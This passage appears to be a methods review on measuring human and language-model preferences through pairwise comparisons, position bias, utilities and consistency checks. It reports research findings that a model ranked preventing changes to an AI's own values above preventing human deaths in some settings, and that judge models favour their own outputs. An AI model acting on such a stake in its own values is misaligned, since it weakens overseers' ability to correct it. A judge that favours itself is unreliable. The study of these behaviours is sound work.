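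Asking each person the same question several times reveals how strong their preferences are. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows slowly as the items get closer in preference, rising by a roughly fixed amount each time the gap halves. The proof assumes that every repeat is a fresh judgement, but people may remember their previous answer. Existing data may also have too few votes per person. In January 2024, Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which leaves little room for repeats. If the researcher only wants to predict the result of a vote, one answer per person is enough.

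### Ties, order, repeats and attention checks

Allowing ties can improve the data. In simulations by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, scores became more accurate when judges could call similar items equal, but less accurate when judges called clearly different items equal. People also vary in how often they declare ties. The professors declared them in 8.1% of comparisons, while among the painting specialists the rate ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Instructions should therefore explain when to declare a tie, and "I don't know" should be a separate answer.

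The researcher should also randomise which item appears on the left, separately for each judge. Every painting specialist chose the painting labelled A more often than the one labelled B, between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. They may have favoured its position, or A may have been the better painting more often, and randomising the order would have made it possible to tell which.

Asking some questions twice shows how consistent each judge is. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs per specialist, with at least ten other pairs in between, and the specialists gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. A longer gap would make it harder to remember the first answer, and swapping the left and right items would reveal a preference for one side. The repeated pairs should be a random sample, since repeating only close ones would make judges look less consistent. With 30 repeats, the margin of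 error for a judge who is consistent 80% of the time is about 14 percentage points.

Some online workers click at random to get paid quickly. Limiting the number of tasks per person reduces the damage; Narimanzadeh and colleagues allowed no more than 50. The painting study also made specialists look at each pair for at least ten seconds. Researchers can also include "gold" pairs with known answers. If no expert is available, *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) suggests using pairs that more than ten people have judged and on which at least 90% agree.

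The Crowd-BT method also estimates how often each judge is right. It ignores judges who are right half the time, as if by guessing, and reverses the answers of those who are nearly always wrong. This makes sense for questions with correct answers, such as which of two texts is harder to read. It is dangerous for preferences, because someone with unusual tastes would seem nearly always wrong, and the method would count their votes for the other side. Attention checks in a preference study should therefore use questions of fact, such as which of two proposals mentions a new bus route.

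### Signs of a poor design

A researcher can find some faults in a set of pairs before scoring by drawing each item as a point and each comparison as a line. If the drawing splits into separate parts, no comparison links the scores in one part to those in another. If only one line joins two parts, their relative position depends on the answers to that one question.

Even a fully linked design can fail if all the results between two groups go the same way. In an example from Chen, Bennett and colleagues, A and B each beat the other at least once, as do C and D. The only other results are that A beats C and B beats D. The best-fitting gap between the two groups is then infinite. The usual remedy, adding an imaginary opponent, makes the gap finite, but its size then depends partly on the software's settings. Asking more people to compare items from different groups is a better solution.

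Near-unanimous answers usually mean the pairs were too easy. A comparison that one side wins 95% of the time carries only about 0.29 bits of information. But a study that asks only about close pairs will make people seem to disagree more than they do. In the survey of professors, a ranking based on the rest of the field predicted each person's choices 66.5% of the time in computer science and 79.2% in economics. Van Buskirk and colleagues note that these figures would probably have been higher if everyone had compared every pair, because the survey concentrated on journals of similar rank. Agreement rates from studies that chose their pairs differently are therefore not comparable. An adaptive study can avoid this problem by also asking about some pairs chosen at random and calculating agreement from those alone.

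## Eliciting preferences from a language model

A language model doesn't get tired, so a researcher can easily repeat questions. The researcher can also ask each question in a new conversation, where the model has no record of earlier answers that could make it look more consistent than it is. However, a model's answer can change with details that should not matter, such as which option comes first or which letter labels it. A good procedure varies those details to find out which preferences stay the same.

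### From question to record

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model ranks 20 policies, which form 190 pairs. She first writes a question that fits the model's role and specifies the allowed answers. In *Utility Engineering*, an influential study of models' values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two possible states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". One-letter replies are easy to read, but people rarely use models this way. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let models write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before choosing. They found the same broad patterns when they asked for a single letter.

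Next, she shows each pair in both orders, equally often. Mazeika and colleagues found that when choices were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". If the first option is always labelled A, reversing the order can show that something besides the content affects the answer, but not whether it is the position or the letter. Assigning labels at random, independently of the order, separates the two effects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used random labels, both orders and four wordings of each question.

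The different wordings should all mean the same thing. "Which policy is better?" and "Which policy is fairer?" are different questions. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages and several changes in phrasing, punctuation and labels. But a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can look stable while many close pairs change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied close pairs and found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. That figure comes from only ten questions and two small models.

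The researcher also needs several answers to each version of the question. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model gives its most likely answer almost every time, so a slight leaning and a firm preference look the same. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and asked each question ten times. If the provider reveals the probability of each possible answer, the researcher can use those probabilities instead of repeating the question. But if the model reasons before answering, the probabilities reflect only one line of reasoning.

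Yagubyan had two OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common one. About three in ten pairs produced the same verdict every time, but for a similar share, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the most common one. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position effects may explain some of the variation.

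The 20 policies form 190 pairs. Asking about each pair in two orders and four wordings, with five repeats of each version, gives 40 answers per pair, or 7,600 in all. If the answers were independent, the margin of error for an evenly split pair would be about 15 percentage points. Asking the question 40 times in one order and wording would give a similar margin, but would measure the answer to only that version.

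Some replies will contain no choice. Suppose that in 20 replies the model picks P 12 times, picks Q twice and refuses six times. Ignoring the refusals gives P 86% of the choices, but if the model had answered every time, P's share could have been anywhere from 60% to 90%. The researcher should therefore decide in advance what counts as a readable answer and report refusals separately. In one of its tests, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an unreadable answer as missing, but counts a choice that reverses when the options are swapped as zero preference and keeps it in the average.

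A model may also announce that it is picking at random, which is a readable answer but not a preference. *Multiple latent orderings* allows for this with a probability α that a choice is a coin flip:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) × the Bradley–Terry probability.

If α is 20%, a preference that would otherwise produce 90% of wins produces 82%.

Finally, the researcher stores the proportion of comparisons each item won, separately for each order and wording. "P won 9 of 10 when shown first and 6 of 10 when shown second" is more useful than "P won", because a single verdict gives every pair a winner even when the model can't tell the items apart. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged which of two candidates had the higher value of a measured property. Its accuracy was near chance when the values were close and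 only about 65% when they were furthest apart.

### Position bias and indifference

The table shows how four imaginary models would choose between policies P and Q.

| Model | Picks P when P is first | Picks P when Q is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mildly prefers P, no position bias | 73% | 73% | 73% |
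| Mildly prefers P, strong position bias | 99% | 5% | 52% |

If a model always chooses the option listed first, a researcher who always lists P first would conclude that the model firmly prefers P. Averaging the results from both orders corrects that mistake, but it gives 50%, the same result as for a model that chooses at random. The average therefore doesn't distinguish position bias from indifference.

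It can also hide a real preference. The last two models both favour P by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, but for the last model, being listed first adds four points to an option. That model picks P with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5)) when P is first and 1/(1 + exp(3)) when P is second, an average of 52%. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings made by AI judges, calculates the same effect. When the analysis leaves out position, a judge's estimated sensitivity to quality falls from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect grows to 4.

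A researcher who stores the two orders separately can distinguish the preference from the position effect. For the last model, the log odds of picking P are 5 when P comes first and −3 when it comes second. Their average, 1, is the preference, and half their difference, 4, is the position effect. But estimating these log odds requires many answers. With ten answers per order, the model would pick the first option all 20 times in more than half of experiments, and a model with a position effect but no preference could give the same answers.

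Mazeika and colleagues argue that when models have to choose between two options, they express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made choices easier to predict across many models.

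This evidence fits ordinary bias as well as it fits their explanation. If the letter A gave an option a fixed bonus, the bonus would decide only close choices, and averaging would largely cancel it. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 without the test detecting it. A better test would allow "no preference" as an answer. If the model chose it for the $3,000 question but not for the other two, the case for indifference would be much stronger.

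Position effects are still common. Chetvergov and colleagues found them in all 18 model configurations that gave enough readable answers. Ten favoured option A and eight favoured option B, so averaging across models would hide most of the bias. The most affected configuration chose A about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased one.

### Asking for a whole list

A model can also sort all the items in one reply, which takes much less compute than comparing them in pairs. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) had a model rank 15 test cases both ways.

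| | One list | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1 | 105 |
| Time | 98 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Cost | $0.02 | $0.47 |
| Correlation with a reference ranking | 0.864 | 0.854 |

The difference in accuracy is too small to matter with 15 items. The 105 questions cost as much as 23 lists, and they covered each pair only once. Asking about each pair in both orders would have doubled the cost.

One list is not enough because the result depends on the order in which the model reads the items. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested three small open models by having them rank 25 films or books for a user, with the same items shuffled 20 times. The average Kendall's tau between two of a model's rankings was between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that two rankings put 15% to 21% of the pairs in opposite orders on average.

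Combining three shuffled lists raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. Repeatedly asking for the best item, removing it and shuffling the rest raised tau to between 0.76 and 0.83, but took 25 steps instead of one. Another method most often put an item the user later chose in the top five, and in the cases Bito and colleagues checked, it gave each starting position a roughly equal chance of reaching the top. But its tau was below 0.13, so its full rankings were close to random. A method can therefore treat positions equally on average and still produce unreliable individual lists. Stronger models may depend less on the starting order, which researchers can check by shuffling their own items.

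*Interestingness First Classifiers* compared the stability of lists and pairs by producing 20 rankings with each. The average tau between rankings was 0.85 for pairs and 0.62 for lists with five items, and 0.77 for pairs and 0.69 for lists with seven. But each ranking from pairs combined at least 10 answers for five items, or 21 for seven, whereas each list was a single reply. In the experiment by Bito and colleagues, combining three lists raised tau by 0.10 to 0.14. A similar gain would close the gap for seven items but not for five.

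A model asked to rank a list may also omit an item or repeat one, a problem that doesn't arise with pairs. Bito and colleagues avoided this by ranking the items by the probability the model assigned to each item's marker, which gives every item exactly one place. If the model writes its ranking as ordinary text, a program should check each list for missing and repeated items. Placing a missing item last would record an accidental omission as a low preference, so it is safer to discard the list, shuffle the items and ask again. The researcher should also record how often each item is missing, because a model that repeatedly omits the same item may be avoiding the topic.

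For 20 policies, a sensible compromise is to collect ten or more shuffled lists and then ask directly about the pairs whose order keeps changing. If the study's conclusions depend on a pair, the researcher should ask about it too, even if the lists agree on its order.

### The case against pairs

A model can also grade each item separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that direct comparison makes a model focus on superficial differences, as an interviewer choosing between two engineers might favour the more fluent speaker. The paper tests several models on two datasets. In one, each pair contained an answer that followed the instructions and another that looked good but did not follow them. The other dataset contained ordinary answers. The table shows how often the models' verdicts matched people's.

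| Model | Misleading answers: grades | Misleading answers: pairs | Ordinary answers: grades | Ordinary answers: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Grading was better than pairwise comparison at exposing misleading answers, but its lead shrank from 16 points for the weakest model to 2 points for GPT-4o. Pairwise comparison was better for ordinary answers, by 17 points with GPT-4o. Ties may explain part of that lead, because Jeong and colleagues used plain grades for the ordinary answers, and plain grades often tie. For the misleading answers, they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and such averages rarely tie.

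*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much ties can limit the use of grades for choosing between answers. GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different grades, and it gave both answers the same grade in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. Choosing by grade achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over random choice, while choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. Where the grades tied but the reference labels did not, direct comparison favoured the better answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences that did not appear in its grades.

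The advantage did not hold for every task. Pairwise comparison did better at picking the best of four answers in an analysis of incomplete data, but grading did better in a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for computation.

Other studies support the argument that pairwise comparison amplifies bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features to answers that a judge model favored but that did not make the answers better. This reversed about 35% of preferences from pairwise comparisons and 9% of those from grades. The figure for grades may be lower partly because grades are coarse, and a grade that doesn't change with real differences won't change with irrelevant ones either.

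*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found such a case among models that judge recorded speech, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five models that could compare pairs preferred a recording when the researchers made it 6 decibels louder, choosing the louder version 57.8% of the time on average. One of these models still gave the two versions identical grades, so equal grades are weak evidence that a judge ignores loudness. Grades can also be biased, as the speaker's emotion significantly affected the grades of four of the five models tested.

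Whether preferring the louder version counts as an error depends on the model's role. Human listeners also preferred it, 61.2% of the time, so a model that shares this preference predicts listeners' choices well even though it judges speech quality poorly. The models' preference for wordier speech is harder to justify in either role. They chose the wordier of two sentences with the same meaning 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for people, though only 15 people took part.

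Jeong and colleagues propose having the model assess each answer separately in writing before comparing them. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading answers from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with grades, but lowered it on ordinary answers from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's results barely changed. The method makes most sense for weaker models and for texts whose writers may be trying to impress the judge.

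When a study measures a model's own preferences, researchers have no correct answers to use in detecting superficial biases. If the description of policy P is longer and more vivid than that of Q, the model may be responding to the description rather than the policy. Researchers should match the descriptions in length and tone, or write a short and a long version of each and check whether the model still prefers the same policy when the other one has the longer description.

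### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

Most of these studies force a choice, which can have large effects. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared two kinds of preference in 24 models. Models gave "stated" preferences by choosing between two values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. They gave "revealed" preferences by choosing between actions in concrete dilemmas that set the values against each other. The researchers ranked 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, both with forced choices and with "equal preference" and "depends" as extra options.

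| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings. They attribute the improvement in the second row to neutral answers removing weak preferences from the stated ranking, which left the choices the model made without being forced to. In that set-up, more capable models also tended to have higher correlations. When choices were forced throughout, there was no clear relationship between capability and correlation.

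The low correlation in the third row may reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between the two kinds of preference, so it doesn't prove that models have no stable values. Models gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, and some gave them to nearly all the dilemmas. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of them, its ranking is based on just 12 choices, too few to put 16 values in order. Frequent neutrality is still informative, because a model that answers "depends" to most dilemmas may have no general order of values.

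The researcher can allow neutral answers and then force a choice on the same pair in a separate conversation, since neither format is enough alone. If the model is neutral in the first conversation but chooses P in 95% of the forced trials, it leans consistently toward P, though not enough to rule out a neutral answer. If the forced trials split evenly whichever option is listed first, there is no sign of a preference.

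### Do ratings, choices and free text measure the same thing?

Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 model configurations on the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote their own. Other programs then identified the values expressed in the written responses.

Ratings and choices largely agreed. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 passed every check the researchers had set in advance. The researchers also ranked ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, separately by the model's ratings, choices, and free-text answers. The typical rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text.

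Different formats can elicit very different preferences, as they did when GLM-4.7 responded to one situation. The model gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model wrote its own response, it focused on legal options and safety.

The lower correlations for free text don't prove that models express different values when they write, because poor measurement would lower the correlations even if a model's values stayed the same. One of the programs detected no values in nearly half of the written responses, and the programs often gave different results for the same text. No configuration had enough usable text in all four sets of situations to pass the researchers' checks. Ratings and choices seem to measure overlapping things, but the link with free text remains uncertain. A study should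 report the formats separately instead of averaging them.

In the same experiment, when a model compared its own earlier response with those written for the test, it usually chose its own, regardless of the order in which they were shown. On a scale from −1 (always the other response) to 1 (always its own), the typical result was 0.79. This preference would distort many studies, so researchers who use a model to judge texts should avoid including texts that the model wrote.

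### Utilities and the dispute over them

With proportions for enough pairs, a researcher can calculate a score for each item, which economists call its utility. Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average utility, μ, and its own spread, σ:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)).

*Utility Engineering* collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative ones. Utilities fitted to the choices predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity. They concluded that value systems had emerged in models in a meaningful sense.

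They assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b* and estimated *a* and *b* for each country. They then calculated exchange rates, or how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States equalled one in Japan.

A weak preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries, so that saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.46 to the utility. If saving one life in Japan has a utility 0.46 higher than saving one in the United States, the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life. But if every σ is 1, the model would choose the Japanese life only 63% of the time. Researchers should report the direct choices alongside the exchange rate, because the rate alone makes the preference look much stronger than it is.

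Later work agrees that models' choices are regular enough to predict but disagrees about what the utilities represent. *Multiple latent orderings* argues that a single model's choices often mix several preference orders, which a single set of utilities would blend together. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' numerical answers are consistent with one another. For example, if a model reports that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also report that $10 would make them indifferent to exchanging the two. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers to such questions.

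Utilities may also fail to predict what a model does outside the choice task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model won. Other models compared the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance.

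The tasks left room for improvement, since work written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. Models also responded to some consequences. Work written when winning would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of its comparisons against work with no stated outcome. The experiment is good evidence that a preferred outcome doesn't act as a reward for these models. It is weaker evidence that the preferences are meaningless, because a conscientious writer might do equally good work for any acceptable cause. The choices could still predict other choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices among actions with uncertain outcomes described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

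A model's preferences can also depend on the task in which the question is asked. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the same questions alone and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on matters such as culture and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 5% of tests would show a difference by chance alone, so there is no sign that temperature mattered.

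In a second experiment, they calculated utilities for 50 outcomes in each setting. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, as expected when outcomes range from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. Closer comparisons were less stable, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that gap is inevitable because the estimates are imprecise, but some differences could affect a judgement about safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none when answering the question alone.

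Context still influences a model's answer when the question comes without a surrounding task. All five models favoured richer countries more in that setting than they did on average across the five settings. A researcher who wants to know how a model will choose when it writes news articles should therefore ask while it is writing one. To describe the model in general, she should vary the setting as well as the order and wording.

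## Testing whether the answers are consistent

A researcher can test a judge's answers for consistency before she has any human judgements to compare them with. She can look for answers that contradict one another, and she can repeat the questions to see whether the answers change. A judge can pass either check and fail the other.

### Counting circular triads

Three items form a circular triad when the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Suppose a model compares five policies in all ten pairs. Policy A beats every other policy, and E loses to every other policy. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so these three form a circular triad. Policies A to E therefore have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, respectively.

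These totals are enough to work out the number of circular triads. Five items form ten groups of three. In any group that isn't circular, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 groups, which is 6 for A, 1 each for B, C and D, and 0 for E. That makes nine groups without a circle and leaves one circular triad. For *n* items, the number is

*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all items.

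In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a coefficient of consistency, ζ, which compares *T* with the largest number of circular triads possible:

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max,

where *T*max is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if it is even. Five items can have at most five circular triads, so the coefficient here is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

With so few items, 0.8 is weak evidence of consistency. If a judge tosses a coin for every answer, a quarter of all triads will be circular on average. Of the 1,024 ways to answer ten questions, 240 produce at most one circular triad, so random answers would score 0.8 or higher 23% of the time. Random answers score 0.5 on average with five items but only 0.14 with 20, so the coefficient is more informative for larger sets. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels to appear on maps, used software that reports the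 number of circular triads to expect from random choices.

People's careful answers also contain some contradictions. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 participants compared motives in pairs, and 8% of the triads broke transitivity, compared with 2.6% when they ordered age, height and weight. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had language models compare long answers to questions and found violations in 4.7% of triads for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates appear to leave out some triads that could not have been circular, so counting every triad would give lower rates.

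An average can also hide where the contradictions are. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were circular, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. The share of documents makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because eight summaries form 56 triads and a single circular one was enough for a document to count. But for one document, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triads were circular, more than coin flips would produce on average. A researcher who compares several sets of items should therefore report the results for each set as well as the average.

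### Missing pairs and ties

The formula for *T* requires an answer for every pair. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a way to estimate the coefficient from a random sample of pairs. The researcher looks only at triads for which she has all three answers and finds the share that are circular. She then multiplies this share by the total number of triads, divides by *T*max and subtracts the result from 1. (The paper's formula for the share has the number of pairs in the denominator, a misprint for the number of triads.)

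For example, 20 policies form 190 pairs and 1,140 triads. If the researcher asks about a random half of the pairs, she will have all three answers for about 140 triads. If seven of those are circular, the share is 5%. The total number of triads is 3.45 times *T*max, so the estimated coefficient is 1 − 0.05 × 3.45, or 0.83.

This works only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers, which rules out data from a sorting algorithm.

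The usual *T*max is wrong when ties are allowed. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that four items can form at most two inconsistent triads without ties, but four with them. The larger number includes triads that are inconsistent without being circular. For instance, *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. This standard is harsh, since the drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar would fail it. It makes sense to report such cases separately from circles. Another option is to count the fewest answers that would have to change to give a valid order with ties allowed, as in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). In the five-policy example, changing one answer is enough.

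### Agreement between repeated runs

A judge can avoid circular triads and still give useless answers. Pokharel and colleagues imagine a judge who shuffles the items before each run and answers every question according to the shuffled order. This judge gets a perfect coefficient of 1 but gives a new order every time. Another judge might repeat the same answers every time, including any circular triads, and so agree perfectly with itself despite a low coefficient. The researcher therefore also needs to collect the answers at least twice, work out an order from each run and compare the orders with Kendall's tau.

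In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the brain's frontal lobes chose between the two options in each pair 15 times. Their choices often changed, but how often they chose each option still fitted a single order with some random variation.

Pokharel and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency in three small open models. The models decided which of two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs. In the table, the first number is the coefficient of consistency and the second is the tau between two runs.

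| Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | 0.867; 0.880 | 0.815; 0.885 | 0.793; 0.930 |
| 561 young people | 0.917; 0.923 | 0.851; 0.887 | 0.839; 0.925 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900; 0.895 | 0.839; 0.896 | 0.819; 0.897 |

Llama had the highest coefficient and Qwen the highest tau in each row, and also for a fourth group, single adults. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by only one of these measures can mislead. The principle is sound, but Qwen's lead in tau is substantial only for families. For young people and emergency patients, Qwen's tau was 0.001 higher than the next model's.

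The two runs also drew their pairs separately, so only about 40% of the pairs in one run appeared in the other. A low tau could mean that the model answered inconsistently or that the runs covered different pairs. Using the same pairs in both runs would rule out the second explanation and show how many individual answers changed.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they included more cases. This isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, although they took it as such, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of one group. Three cases from a random subset are three random cases from the whole group, so the expected share stays the same under any model. Circular triads did become rarer as the number of items grew in their simulations of the Bradley–Terry model, but there each added item extended the range of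 scores.

They advise starting with a complete set of comparisons among about 30 items, then covering more pairs if the coefficient is high but runs disagree. If the coefficient is low, they argue, more data won't fix the problem. That is too pessimistic when the contradictions come from random error, because repeating questions can average it out. In their own simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, tau between runs was about 0.55 with 20 items but 0.79 with 100, because each item was compared with more others.

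### Checking the win rates

Counting circular triads treats every answer as a win or a loss. If the judge has answered each question many times, the researcher can also check whether the win rates fit together. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The moderate version requires at least 70%, the lower of the two rates. The weak version requires only 50%, which is enough for the majority preferences to form an order. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that the strong rule follows from placing the items on a single scale. If A is above B and B is above C, the distance from A to C is at least as large as either of the other two distances, so A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

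Answers can contain almost no circles and still break the strong rule often. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer, compare every pair among 80 survey responses. Only 639 of the 82,160 triads were circular, which gives a coefficient of consistency of 0.97, but the strong rule held in just 80.2% of triads. People often break the rule too. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that numerous experiments contradict it and that most models of random choice don't satisfy it. Breaking the rule is therefore not a sign of irrationality, but it does mean that a single set of scores will predict some pairs badly.

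Passing a test of transitivity may be only weak evidence that the answers are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. With ten answers per pair, such a test will often find no violation because it has too little data. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, can also provide evidence for transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used Bayes factors on choices between gambles by ten versions of Llama 2 and 3. The models' choices were generally transitive, and the few clear violations all came from versions trained for chat or instructions.

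### One noisy order or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* goes further by testing whether any single ordering with random noise could explain a model's answers. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: city populations, half-lives, jokes, and dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.

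For each model and task, the researchers ordered the items by average win rate. They then fitted a curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' averages, assuming only that a larger gap never lowers the higher-ranked item's win rate. They simulated data from this curve to measure how far the win rates would break the strong rule by chance. The real violations were larger in nearly every case, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

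The test rules out a single order only if the noise is independent and equally large for every item. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the spread differ between items, so it can break the strong rule even when the items have a single clear order. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with spreads of 0.3, 0.3 and 2. A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time because C's utility varies so much.

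The paper's explanation is that models switch between several orders. Its mixture model has up to five orders, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and draws every answer from one of them at random. When the researchers hid some pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture usually did at least as well as a single order. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives.

To summarise each mixture, the paper calculates an effective number of orders, which is 2 for two equally common orders and about 1.4 if one of the two accounts for 90% of answers. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.57 for the human data, which split into three orders with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common order favoured children and pregnant women, while the second favoured doctors and executives. The human data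 combines many people's votes, so the split may reflect disagreement between people rather than individuals switching between orders.

The counts for models may be unreliable. Four of the 29 fits, including the one for Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine, failed checks on whether the calculation had settled on a stable answer. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orders well but did worse with five, so 4.89 is better read as "many" than as a precise count. Several orders also don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B switched between ranking Denver third and 41st by population among the 50 cities, which is a factual inconsistency.

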